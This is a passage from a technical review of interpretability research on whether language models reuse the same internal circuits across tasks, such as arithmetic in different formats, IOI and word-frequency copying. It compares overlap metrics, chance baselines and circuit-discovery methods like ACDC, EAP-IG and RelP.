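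Kisako and colleagues then chose a language task and an arithmetic task that seemed especially likely to share a circuit, because sentences and arithmetic expressions both have nested structure. In "6 + 2 * 5" the 2 and the 5 belong together, just as "many" and "students" do in "many students study". They asked the models which part of an expression to calculate first, and which word was the head of the most deeply nested phrase in a sentence. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B got at least 90% on both tasks, but neither task's circuit could perform the other task.

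More surprisingly, the circuit for deciding what to calculate first didn't transfer well to calculation itself, or the other way round, even though a person normally decides the order as part of calculating. The group suggests that the models may combine several terms at once or rely on memorised patterns instead of working through an expression step by step, but their experiments didn't test this. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about predicting circuit reuse from how people would divide up a task.

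Circuit size affected some of these comparisons. In the main analysis, each circuit contained the top 2.5% of edges, regardless of how many the task needed. At this size, the Llama-3.1 8B circuit for writing out expressions could also calculate reasonably well. The group thinks this circuit may have included edges that writing out doesn't need. When they kept only enough edges to reach 85% faithfulness in Qwen3 8B, transfer from the writing-out circuits fell, but the separation between language and arithmetic remained.

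### Arithmetic in digits, words and code

Models use similar circuits for digits and number words, but they are often much worse at sums written in words. De Varda's group tested whether shared circuitry predicts when a model can solve the same problem in a different format. They used 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and 2,000 additions and subtractions written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

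They scored individual MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt. For "44 + 22 =", the comparison prompt was "44 − 22 =". They recorded the model's answer to each, whether right or wrong, and defined M as its preference for the first answer over the second, scaled to be 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Using the model's own answers matters because the correct answers would point to a circuit the model ought to use, even when it uses another. They then estimated each neuron's effect on M with the gradient approximation to patching, and defined the circuit for each format as the top 1% of neurons by average score.

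| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard overlap with digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit are also in the digit circuit, compared with the 1% expected by chance. The last column compares the 13 models, and those with more overlap tended to be more accurate. But with so few models, a third factor such as general ability could explain both the higher overlap and the higher accuracy.

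The results for individual problems are harder to explain this way, because they compare problems within one model. De Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the digit circuit's neurons on each verbal problem. In 12 of the 13 models, this total was higher for the English problems that the model got right, with a median correlation of 0.38. The answer was almost always wrong when the total was low, and more likely to be right but still uncertain when it was high. Using the digit circuit therefore seems necessary, or nearly so, for a correct answer, but not sufficient.

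Since the scores are estimates, the group also patched the neurons directly. They ran the model on a verbal problem with its signs flipped, and gave the digit circuit's neurons the values those neurons had on the original problem. The more this restored the model's original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much larger than for random neurons. This shows that neurons chosen on digits causally affect the model's answers to verbal problems.

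In Llama-3.1 8B, circuit use predicted correctness less well than the model's uncertainty about its next token. Uncertainty explained slightly more of the variation in correctness in English and about two to four times as much in Italian and Spanish, though circuit use still added some information. When the group balanced the samples so that the model got 80% of problems right in every format, the circuit from any format, not just digits, predicted success in the others.

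Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested transfer between formats more directly in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, comparing symbolic sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each format, they ranked neurons in the later layers by their effect on problems the model solved correctly. The overlap among all three formats was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 or so neurons per layer, and fell as they added lower-ranked ones. This suggests that the formats share a core of high-ranked neurons, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to each format.

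Naganna and colleagues next took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model fails because the shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the two formats use different circuits.

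The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the group studied layers from 16 onwards because a linear probe could read the answer from the residual stream at around that depth. The copied activations may therefore already contain the answer. If so, the patch shows that the later layers represent answers in a form that works across formats, but it doesn't show that the model used the same neurons for the calculation in the failed run. Patching information about the two numbers before the model has the answer would be a better test of shared calculation.

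*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes attention heads in Pythia-410M that respond to the relative number of two letters in an artificial string. Ablating eight of these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task with ordinary sentences, where the model had to judge which of two claims more reports supported. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. The heads contribute to both kinds of comparison, but the effect is modest, so other components may account for much of the model's performance.

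### Where circuits overlap and what transfers

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle examined the edges that appeared in all of their circuits to check whether related tasks share parts only because every task has to read text and produce a word. These edges ran through the whole model, whereas edges that handled basic reading should be in the early layers. Nearly all of the shared edges connected one MLP block to another, and every circuit included every MLP block.

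Excluding these common edges cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The common edges therefore explain only part of the similarity between tasks. Tasks that share an edge may also be doing different computations, because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and two tasks can use different ones. When the group compared individual neurons, overlap was low for nearly all pairs of tasks.

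Zhang's group found a clearer division in the past-tense task. English and Chinese shared several early heads but far fewer later ones, and the parts that handle English tense were in layer 19 and above. The division isn't complete, though, because the shared heads that promote the verb were in layer 21. The arithmetic studies can't establish whether sharing declines in later layers because they examined only the last token, so they couldn't detect whether tasks share the parts that process numbers at earlier positions.

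The studies also tested transfer in different ways:

| Study | Parts compared | Test beyond overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Mondorf and colleagues | Single activations | Ran one task's circuit on another task |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Checked head roles in IOI; ablated the same parts in both languages for past tense |
| Hanna and colleagues | Edges, components and neurons | Ran one task's circuit on another task |
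| Kisako and colleagues | Edges | Ran one task's circuit on another task |
| de Varda and colleagues | MLP neurons at the last token | Patched the digit circuit's neurons within verbal problems |
| Naganna and colleagues | Late MLP neurons at the last token | Copied activations from one format to another |

Running one task's circuit on another task tests whether the circuit contains enough of the right parts, but a low score is ambiguous. In Mondorf's experiments, the fixed averages could have caused the failure. Hanna's and Kisako's groups avoided that problem by taking replacement values from the new task's own corrupted inputs. Even then, a circuit that lacks only one essential connection can score near zero.

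Ablating or patching the same parts in two tasks can show that both tasks depend on them, even when neither task's circuit is sufficient for the other task. Only Naganna's group moved activations between versions of a task, which tests both whether the versions use the same parts and whether those parts carry interchangeable information.

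## Does shared circuitry mean a shared algorithm?

When the circuits for two tasks share a component, it may do the same job in both, a different job in each, or something that the model needs for almost any text. Counting shared components doesn't distinguish these cases, but only the first is evidence of a shared algorithm.

Li and Subramani tested this most directly by comparing the circuits for six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their results depend heavily on whether a circuit consists of whole components or single neurons, and on how those parts are selected.

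### Overlap, consistency and specificity

Jaccard overlap compares the circuits of two tasks, A and B:

J(A, B) = number of components in both circuits / number in at least one

Li and Subramani also wanted to know whether a task has a stable circuit in the first place. They extracted a separate circuit Cᵢ for each of 1,000 examples of a task, keeping the K% of components with the largest estimated effects. The task's circuit, S_P, contains the components that appear in at least a proportion P of these individual circuits. Their measure of consistency is

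Reuse@P = average over examples of (number of components in both S_P and Cᵢ / number in Cᵢ)

Suppose three examples of a task have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. With P at 100%, S_P is {a, b} and Reuse@P is 50%. With P at 50%, S_P also includes c, which appears in two of the three circuits, and Reuse@P rises to 67%. Reuse@P measures how much the circuits for one task's examples overlap, so a high value isn't evidence that other tasks use the same components.

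Components can recur without mattering much, so the next measure compares the harm from removing S_P with the harm from removing a random set that has the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S_P) / normal accuracy

If a model gets 90% right normally, 60% with the random set removed and 15% with S_P removed, the necessity is 0.5. A single random set is a weak control because it may include an important component, so Xu repeated each ablation with ten random sets. For the Greater-Than task in Pythia 1B, removing random heads had no measurable effect on average, so the heads he had selected clearly mattered. For IOI in OLMo 1B, removing the selected heads did only 1.8 times as much harm as removing random ones.

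Necessity still can't distinguish a component that one task needs from one that every task needs. The specificity gap is meant to do this:

specificity gap for A = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

If removing task A's own circuit lowers performance on A by 70 percentage points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 40, the gap is 30 points. A gap near zero means the other circuits are about as important to A as its own.

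### How much overlap to expect by chance

Merullo and colleagues found 29 heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit and 28 in its Colored Objects circuit, with 25 in both. If the two circuits were random draws from the model's 384 heads, each of the 29 would have a 28 in 384 chance of being in the other circuit. The expected number of shared heads is therefore

29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1

Two random circuits of this size would rarely share more than six heads. Even if only a quarter of the model's heads, those in suitable layers, could belong to either circuit, we would expect only eight or nine in common. The actual overlap of 25 heads is far larger than either figure.

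However, both calculations assume that all eligible heads are equally likely to be in a circuit. Suppose a model has 20 heads that every task needs, and each task adds eight or nine more at random. Two such circuits would share about 20 heads and have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.55, even if the tasks had nothing else in common. The random baseline would still be about 0.04. An overlap well above the baseline can therefore rule out chance, but it could come entirely from heads that every task needs.

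The problem is worse for MLP blocks because there are so few of them. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP blocks. Li and Subramani's main circuits for this model have about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, an overlap of at least 0.85. Two tasks' circuits shared about 20 components on average, and each had two to four of its own. This overlap is no higher than we would get by picking MLP blocks at random, though it is much higher than we would get by picking uniformly from all heads and MLP blocks.

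Llama-3.2-3B is more informative, with 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Its addition circuit includes all 28 blocks, so it automatically shares every MLP block in any other circuit. On average, the addition circuit shares 26 components with another task's circuit, and about 18 of these are MLP blocks, judging from the published counts. The other eight or so are attention heads, compared with fewer than two expected by chance. Among heads alone, the overlap is about 0.12. Some heads do seem to be useful for many tasks, but most of the overlap with the addition circuit comes from MLP blocks.

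A better baseline is the overlap with an unrelated task, found by the same method in the same model. It also helps to know how well two circuits for the same task agree, because that limits how much agreement we can expect between tasks. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which examines models that grade text, includes the second check. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two grading tasks shared about half or more of their components. Circuits from two halves of the data for one task agreed at least as well, so sampling noise doesn't explain the sharing. The paper treats overlap between tasks as established evidence of shared computation. But agreement between halves doesn't show whether the shared components are specific to grading, since components the model needs for any text would also appear in both halves.

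### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani's tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3 4B.

The May 2026 version of the paper used one attribution method on heads and MLP blocks, and concluded that circuits are largely not specific to their tasks. The current version adds individual MLP neurons and uses two methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). Both multiply a difference in activations by a gradient, but RelP changes how the gradient flows backwards through the model to approximate the results of real patching more closely. For example, it treats the attention weights as constants.

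The following results are for K = 10% and P = 50%. Reuse is the median over models and tasks, and the other two columns are averages.

| Unit | Method | Reuse@P | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

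The model uses much the same whole components for every example of a task, but it also uses them for every other task. Few neurons recur across examples of a task, but those that do are much more specific to that task than whole components are. The average overlap between two tasks' neuron circuits was at most 0.12, and only the two ARC tasks overlapped by more than 0.19. These findings held when Li and Subramani replaced outputs with their averages instead of with zero.

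The small specificity gap for whole components should be read with some caution, because accuracy can't fall below zero. If removing any circuit breaks the model completely, the gap will be zero even when the circuits contain different specialised parts. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a circuit often means removing more than 20 of the 26 MLP blocks, which we would expect to break almost any ability. Necessity is also difficult to interpret in that model, because so few blocks lie outside the circuit that a control with the same number of MLP blocks has to include many of the circuit's own blocks.

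Addition shows that the specificity gap can miss specialisation. In the May version, removing the addition circuit from Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on addition by 99%, and removing other tasks' circuits lowered it by 99% on average. But when Li and Subramani removed only the components that the addition circuit didn't share with another task's circuit, accuracy fell by about 83 points on addition and only 18 points on other tasks. The addition circuit therefore contained specialised components, but the gap didn't reflect them because removing other tasks' circuits also destroyed the model's ability to add.

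Smaller circuits avoid some of this problem. In the current version, with K at 1%, the addition circuit was task-specific in most models. In the two Gemma models, it consists of two or three MLP blocks, mostly in the last few layers, while the most important components for the other tasks are generally in earlier layers.

The component and neuron results are also less directly comparable than they appear in the table. The component circuits include attention heads, while the neuron circuits cover only MLP blocks. Removing a neuron circuit also takes out much less of the model. An average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 2,242 of the model's 239,616 MLP neurons, or just under 1%, so removing it is less likely to break the whole model. Some of the increase in specificity may come from this smaller intervention. But removing neuron circuits still did considerable damage, with a necessity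 of about 0.5, and much of that damage was selective.

### Features instead of neurons

One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so it may not be a natural unit either. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions. Here they express the specificity gap as a percentage of each task's normal accuracy.

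| Unit | Average circuit size | Reuse@P | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | about 24 | 91% to 100% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 2,242 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Features | 226 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits but had a tenth as many units. Removing a task's own feature circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's circuit eliminated 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. Features were also more consistent than neurons on average, but most of the difference came from addition, where Reuse@P was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. Different addition problems apparently use many of the same features even though they use mostly different neurons.

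At one layer, these features left more than half of the variation in the residual stream unexplained, and the ablations kept that part in place. The results also cover only one model. They suggest that smaller units can separate tasks, but they don't establish that features are the right units for describing an algorithm.

IOI is an exception. In Gemma 2 2B, its circuits had almost no necessity and no specificity gap for components, neurons or features. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the IOI examples, the model still got every example right. When they instead removed each example's own most important features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

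Low consistency at this level doesn't mean that the model uses a different algorithm for each pair of names. A head that copies whatever it attends to can follow the same procedure for "Matthew" and "Anna", but the vectors it copies will differ, and so will the features that represent them. The neuron analysis would miss such a head because it doesn't include attention. An algorithm that works on variables can therefore use the same heads across examples while the neurons or features vary. An MLP block can also appear in every circuit while doing different computations in each. No single unit size reliably shows whether two examples or tasks share an algorithm.

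Other studies also find that shared parts and shared organisation do not always go together. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared six kinds of instruction. The most important heads and neurons had limited overlap, but the model formed, passed on and carried out the instructions through a similar hierarchy of stages. Kisako and colleagues note that a circuit for one task may be able to support another even when the two tasks' circuits share few connections, because one component can have several functions.

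A circuit can also work on two tasks without those tasks sharing much of it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits from datasets that mixed two tasks in equal parts. In GPT-2, the circuit from a mixture of IOI and sequence completion scored 0.63 on both tasks, where 1 is roughly the full model's performance. The circuit from sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on IOI, which is worse than the full model does on the altered input. The mixed circuit probably contained separate parts for each task, but someone who saw only its scores might mistake it for a single mechanism.

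### The choice of method

The overlap between circuits partly reflects the method used to find them, not only what the model does. Li and Subramani found that, at the component level, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

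EAP-IG and RelP tend to select different kinds of component. In Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks make up 83% to 100% of the main EAP-IG circuits, depending on the task, but only 19% to 61% of the RelP circuits. RelP also tends to select components from later layers. With fewer MLP blocks in its circuits, RelP gives a lower overlap between tasks, about 0.38. A researcher using EAP-IG could conclude that two tasks share most of their components, while one using RelP on the same model might see mostly separate circuits.

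Some of this disagreement may arise because the methods estimate different things. RelP, as used here, estimates the effect of copying activations from the original input into the altered one, using a gradient calculated on the altered input. EAP-IG averages gradients from several points between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda's distinction between restoring an answer and spoiling it is relevant because components that are important for one can look unimportant for the other. Both methods could be approximately right about what they estimate, but their overlap figures would still not be interchangeable.

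Removing RelP's component circuits did only slightly more harm than removing random components (necessity 0.11). This is another reason not to treat RelP as the more accurate method just because it finds less overlap between tasks. For neurons, the two methods had nearly equal necessity and similar specificity gaps, although they often chose different neurons. Their neuron circuits agreed by more than 0.3 only for addition.

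The finding that neurons are more specific than whole components is fairly robust, but the identity of the components in any one circuit is not. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a related problem, that one task can have several good circuits with little in common. An overlap figure should therefore be reported with its method, circuit size and type of unit, and two figures are comparable only when all three match.

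### Which claims of reuse survive

In their May version, Li and Subramani argued that component overlap may mostly reflect dependence on general infrastructure, rather than related tasks sharing algorithmic building blocks, as Merullo proposed. Their multiple-choice colour task resembles Colored Objects, but its circuit overlapped to a similar extent with the circuit for addition, which shares no obvious algorithm with it.

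This is a serious objection to bare overlap counts, but it weakens Merullo's result less than it first appears. Merullo's group traced only attention heads for its two main tasks, so shared MLP blocks can't have produced the 78% overlap. The two comparison tasks are also some evidence that there isn't a large core of heads that every task needs. The Greater-Than and World Capitals circuits have no heads in common. Greater-Than shares mostly induction heads with the main tasks, while World Capitals shares mover heads. We would expect this if tasks use the same components when they need the same operation.

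The head overlap of about 0.12 between addition and other tasks in Llama-3.2-3B also supports this reading. It is close to the 9% to 13% overlap for Merullo's comparison tasks when we count only heads. The models and methods differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but neither figure suggests that 78% overlap is normal for unrelated tasks.

The objection also applies only partly to the experiment in which Merullo's group redirected the inhibition heads. General infrastructure might explain why a head appears in two circuits, but it wouldn't by itself predict that the mover heads would change where they attended.

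A shared answer format can also raise the overlap between tasks. In Li and Subramani's RelP results, the colour task overlapped with the two ARC tasks by 0.46 to 0.86. The colour task requires finding a colour in a passage and the ARC tasks require scientific knowledge, but all three require the model to answer with the letter of an option. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* concludes that researchers should not presume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

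The other studies vary in how well they address the objection. Zhang's group compared English and Chinese IOI with an unrelated English task and then checked the roles of individual heads, so its case doesn't rest on overlap alone. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle excluded the edges common to all their tasks and found that the remaining overlap hardly changed. De Varda's group studied neurons, where unrelated circuits overlap less, and patched those neurons to check their effect on the answers. The overlaps this group found are small but more informative than a large overlap among MLP blocks.

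Lan's results for number sequences in Llama-2 7B are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm because they lack an unrelated task for comparison. The results from Dutta's group are also weaker, because the group kept so many heads for each reasoning step that the sets would overlap heavily even if the steps didn't share an algorithm.

Heads that researchers select by their role can be much more task-specific than Li and Subramani's whole-component circuits. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looked for heads that represent the task a prompt calls for. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or worked examples. Similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. Whole attention heads can therefore stay consistent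 across prompt styles and still differ between unrelated tasks, at least when researchers look for heads with a particular role rather than everything that affects the answer.

### A common core and its consequences

Li and Subramani also consider the possibility that overlap is something to explain rather than a defect in the method. Training may favour small, reusable mechanisms, such as induction and copy suppression, that a model can apply to new tasks. In that case, the components common to many tasks would be worth studying in themselves, and it would be a mistake to expect every task to have a separate circuit.

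The core they found in Llama-3.2-3B contains 17 components that appear in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks. If each circuit had picked its MLP blocks at random, only about three would be common to all six, so the circuits clearly favour particular blocks. The other three components are attention heads, whose attention from the last token Li and Subramani examined on 16 prompts per task:

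- Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the beginning of the text. This is typical of an attention sink, a head that attends to an uninformative token, often when it has nothing to retrieve.
- Head 15.18 puts 74% on the body of the prompt, more than 99.9% of the heads in the model. It attends heavily to the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic, and the names in IOI.
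- Head 9.21 divides its attention between the opening marker and the body. In multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do.

Head 15.18 is a good candidate for a general-purpose mechanism that retrieves the important items in a prompt. This role is still a hypothesis, because attention patterns don't show what a head writes or how later components use that output. Head 4.10 is a reason not to assume that every member of the core is a reusable step in an algorithm. It is also unclear what the 14 MLP blocks do. Li and Subramani suggest that they might store facts, adjust positional information or put tokens into a form that later layers can use, but the overlap doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

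The training history of OLMo-2-1B also suggests that components can be consistent without carrying out the task. Li and Subramani found that Reuse@P, with P at 95%, was highest during the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44% to 67%, and later fell to 26% or less on every task for the rest of the main training stage. The model's accuracy on addition, ARC and the colour task stayed near chance for most of that stage, so the circuits for these tasks were most consistent before the model could do them. General processing of the prompt explains this consistency more plausibly than an algorithm for the answer does.

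A common core could cause problems for model editing, in which researchers change selected weights to alter a fact or behaviour. If many tasks rely on the same weight matrices, an edit intended for one fact may affect others. Li and Subramani note that this fits earlier evidence of unwanted side effects, and that finding where a model stores a fact doesn't reliably show where to edit it. Their ablations show that many tasks depend on these blocks, but they remove whole blocks, so they don't show that a smaller edit within one would have equally wide effects. The results also apply less directly to methods that steer a model by adding a vector to its activations.

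Editing neurons or features would be more selective but might miss much of the behaviour, as the recurring IOI features in Gemma 2 2B illustrate.

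## Different circuits for the same computation

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model reaches two answers in different ways because the two circuits have few connections in common. A model may have several routes to one answer, and a search that keeps only one can pick a different route each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by changing the words in a task without changing what the model has to do.

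### How ACDC prunes a model

The group used ACDC, an automatic search method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A circuit here is a set of edges between components. ACDC starts with every edge in the model and works backwards from the output:

1. It takes one edge and replaces the signal on it with the signal from an altered prompt, which lacks the information that the task needs.
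2. It measures how far the model's predictions now are from those of the intact model. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
3. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge for good. Otherwise the edge stays.
4. It moves to the next edge, while all the deleted edges continue to carry signals from the altered prompt.

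Each decision therefore depends on the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that τ is 0.0010 and that edges P and Q can each carry the answer alone. On common words, deleting P raises the divergence by 0.0009, so ACDC deletes it. Q is now the only route left, so ACDC keeps it. On rare words, deleting P raises the divergence by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps P and then deletes Q, which the model doesn't need while P remains. The two circuits share no edges, although the model has the same two routes for both kinds of word.

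Models have spare routes of this kind, such as the backup heads that Wang's group found in the IOI circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023), which describes the same behaviour.

### Copying rare and common words

The group's main task was Niu's copying task, in which a pattern of five random words repeats after ten words of filler and the model has to supply the target that followed the first copy. In the altered prompt, random words replace the second copy.

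The group counted how often each word occurs in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, and formed four bands from low to very high frequency. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths, and all the words in a prompt came from one band. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to how common each word is. The group took three separate samples of words for each condition and ran ACDC on each sample in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

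The circuits passed the usual checks. In the four larger models, every circuit by itself kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits brought accuracy below 0.5%. The 70-million-parameter model is a poor test case because the intact model got only 30% to 67% right, depending on the band.

The circuits looked specialised in their structure. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37, and only 27% of the edges in a typical circuit appeared in all five conditions. Circuits for rare words were larger, with about 2,570 edges in the low band and 2,020 in the very high band.

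But two circuits from the same band, found with different samples of words, had an average overlap of only 0.39. Circuits from the same band therefore differed from each other almost as much as circuits from different bands did. The gap in overlap was statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeded 0.032.

### Running each circuit on the other bands

The group then ran each circuit on prompts from the other conditions. These are the results for the largest model:

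| Circuit from | Accuracy on its own condition | Average accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | 79.9% | 91.3% |
| Medium | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| High | 89.5% | 84.6% |
| Very high | 91.9% | 77.5% |
| Control | 92.4% | 85.6% |

Individual rows are misleading because rare words are harder to copy, which is why the low-frequency circuit did better on other words than on its own. The column averages, 88% and 86%, are a fairer comparison because each condition counts equally in both. The difference in the other models was also two to three percentage points.

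In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92% on the two higher bands, about as well as the higher bands' own circuits, but circuits from the higher bands scored only 72% on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits. This is plausible, but comparing circuits of equal size would test it more directly.

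To find out which edges mattered, the group sorted them by how many conditions they appeared in. The edges common to all five conditions gave 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining accuracy gap to the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges unique to one condition scored zero by themselves, and about nine in ten of them appeared in only one of the three samples. The shared edges include most of the previous-token and induction heads that we would expect to do the copying.

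Another experiment started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the "band-specific" edges from one band, and compared the gains in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own condition

In the largest model, the gain was 75.6 points on the circuit's own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The smallest model's transfer efficiency was 81%. Adding the same number of random edges gained only one to three points.

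The paper defines band-specific edges as those unique to one condition. However, in all five models the gains equal the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, while elsewhere the paper calls the contribution of unique edges negligible. The experiment therefore seems to have added every edge outside the common set, including those that a band shares with some of the others. Shared edges would help on those other bands too. The result is still evidence against specialisation, but weaker evidence than if unique edges alone had produced it.

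The added edges helped slightly more on their own condition, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. This advantage vanished when the group set the signals outside the circuit to zero, but doing so also reduced accuracy to almost zero in the three largest models, so any advantage there would have been hard to detect. When the group used average values instead of zeros, the advantage was about seven points in two of the models, though not statistically significant. Weak specialisation therefore remains possible.

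### Swapping internal states

The group also tested the bands without using circuits, by inserting the residual stream from the last position of one prompt into another prompt with words from a different band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Using two prompts from the same band instead changed this rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

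This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, and had no effect in the first three layers. As in Naganna's experiment with arithmetic, the copied state may already contain the answer, regardless of how the model computed it.

The one clear effect of word frequency was that the models settled on their final prediction later for rare words, 78% to 90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The group could not explain the delay. The same heads may still copy both kinds of word, but the processing isn't identical in every respect.

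### Edge-level and source-level tests

How well a circuit performs alone also depends on which signals researchers leave intact. In an edge-level test, only the edges in the circuit carry their normal signals. In a source-level test, if the circuit includes any edge leaving a component, all edges leaving that component carry their normal signals.

An invented model has components A, B and C in successive layers, and the search has found the circuit A → B → output.

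| Edge | Intact in an edge-level test? | Intact in a source-level test? |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | yes | yes |
| A → C | no | yes |
| A → output | no | yes |
| B → C | no | yes |
| B → output | yes | yes |
| C → output | no | no |

The circuit has two edges, but the source-level test leaves five of the model's six edges intact. If the model depends on the edge from A to the output, the circuit will fail the edge-level test but may still pass the source-level one.

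Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the edges common to all five conditions. The source-level score was 22 points higher than the edge-level score in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where accuracy was 12% on the edge-level test and about 97% on the source-level test. That 97% is higher than the full circuits scored on the edge-level test, even though the common edges are only a fraction of those circuits. A researcher who ran only the source-level test would conclude that the common edges explain the task almost completely.

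This doesn't invalidate circuits made of whole attention heads, such as those from Merullo's and Lan's groups, because claiming that certain heads matter is compatible with leaving all their connections intact. But a test that leaves them all intact can't show which connections between the heads matter.

### A task with two different mechanisms

Finding no difference between bands is informative only if the method could have detected one. The group therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a fixed table that it memorised in training.

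Seven of the models learned both rules. The group then ablated parts of these models to check that the rules depended on different components. In six of them, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall of the memorised answers, while removing the MLP blocks from the same layers had the reverse effect. The group ran the full circuit analysis on these six.

| | Copying, largest Pythia model | Two rules, six small models |
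|---|---|---|
| Overlap between searches in the same condition | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on the circuit's own condition | 88% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on another condition | 86% | 58% |

The two-rule task scores a choice between the two rules' answers, so guessing would give 50%. Each circuit therefore did not do much better than guessing on the other rule, and the method passed the check. The overlaps also distinguish the two cases. Compared with the overlap between repeated searches, changing the rule lowered the overlap by 0.58, while changing the word frequency lowered it by only 0.02.

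The two-rule task is an easy case because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The result doesn't show that the method would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components in a pretrained model.

### Subject-verb agreement and the limits of the study

The group repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "the key near the cabinets", in which the nearer noun differs in number from the subject. Circuits transferred well between the three bands that the group could match for word length, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%. A circuit's average advantage on its own band was at most 1.9 points and was statistically significant in only one of the five models.

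The edges that appeared in at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was now better from common nouns to rare ones. This supports the group's view that the asymmetry in the copying task came from circuit size. The group did not repeat the internal-state swaps or the source-level tests on this task.

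The analysis could have missed two kinds of difference in either task. ACDC makes a single decision about each edge for all token positions, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still appear to share it. An edge can also carry different features for different words. The copying test could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The study covers a single model family up to 1.4 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how far the result extends to larger models.

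### Many explanations of one small network

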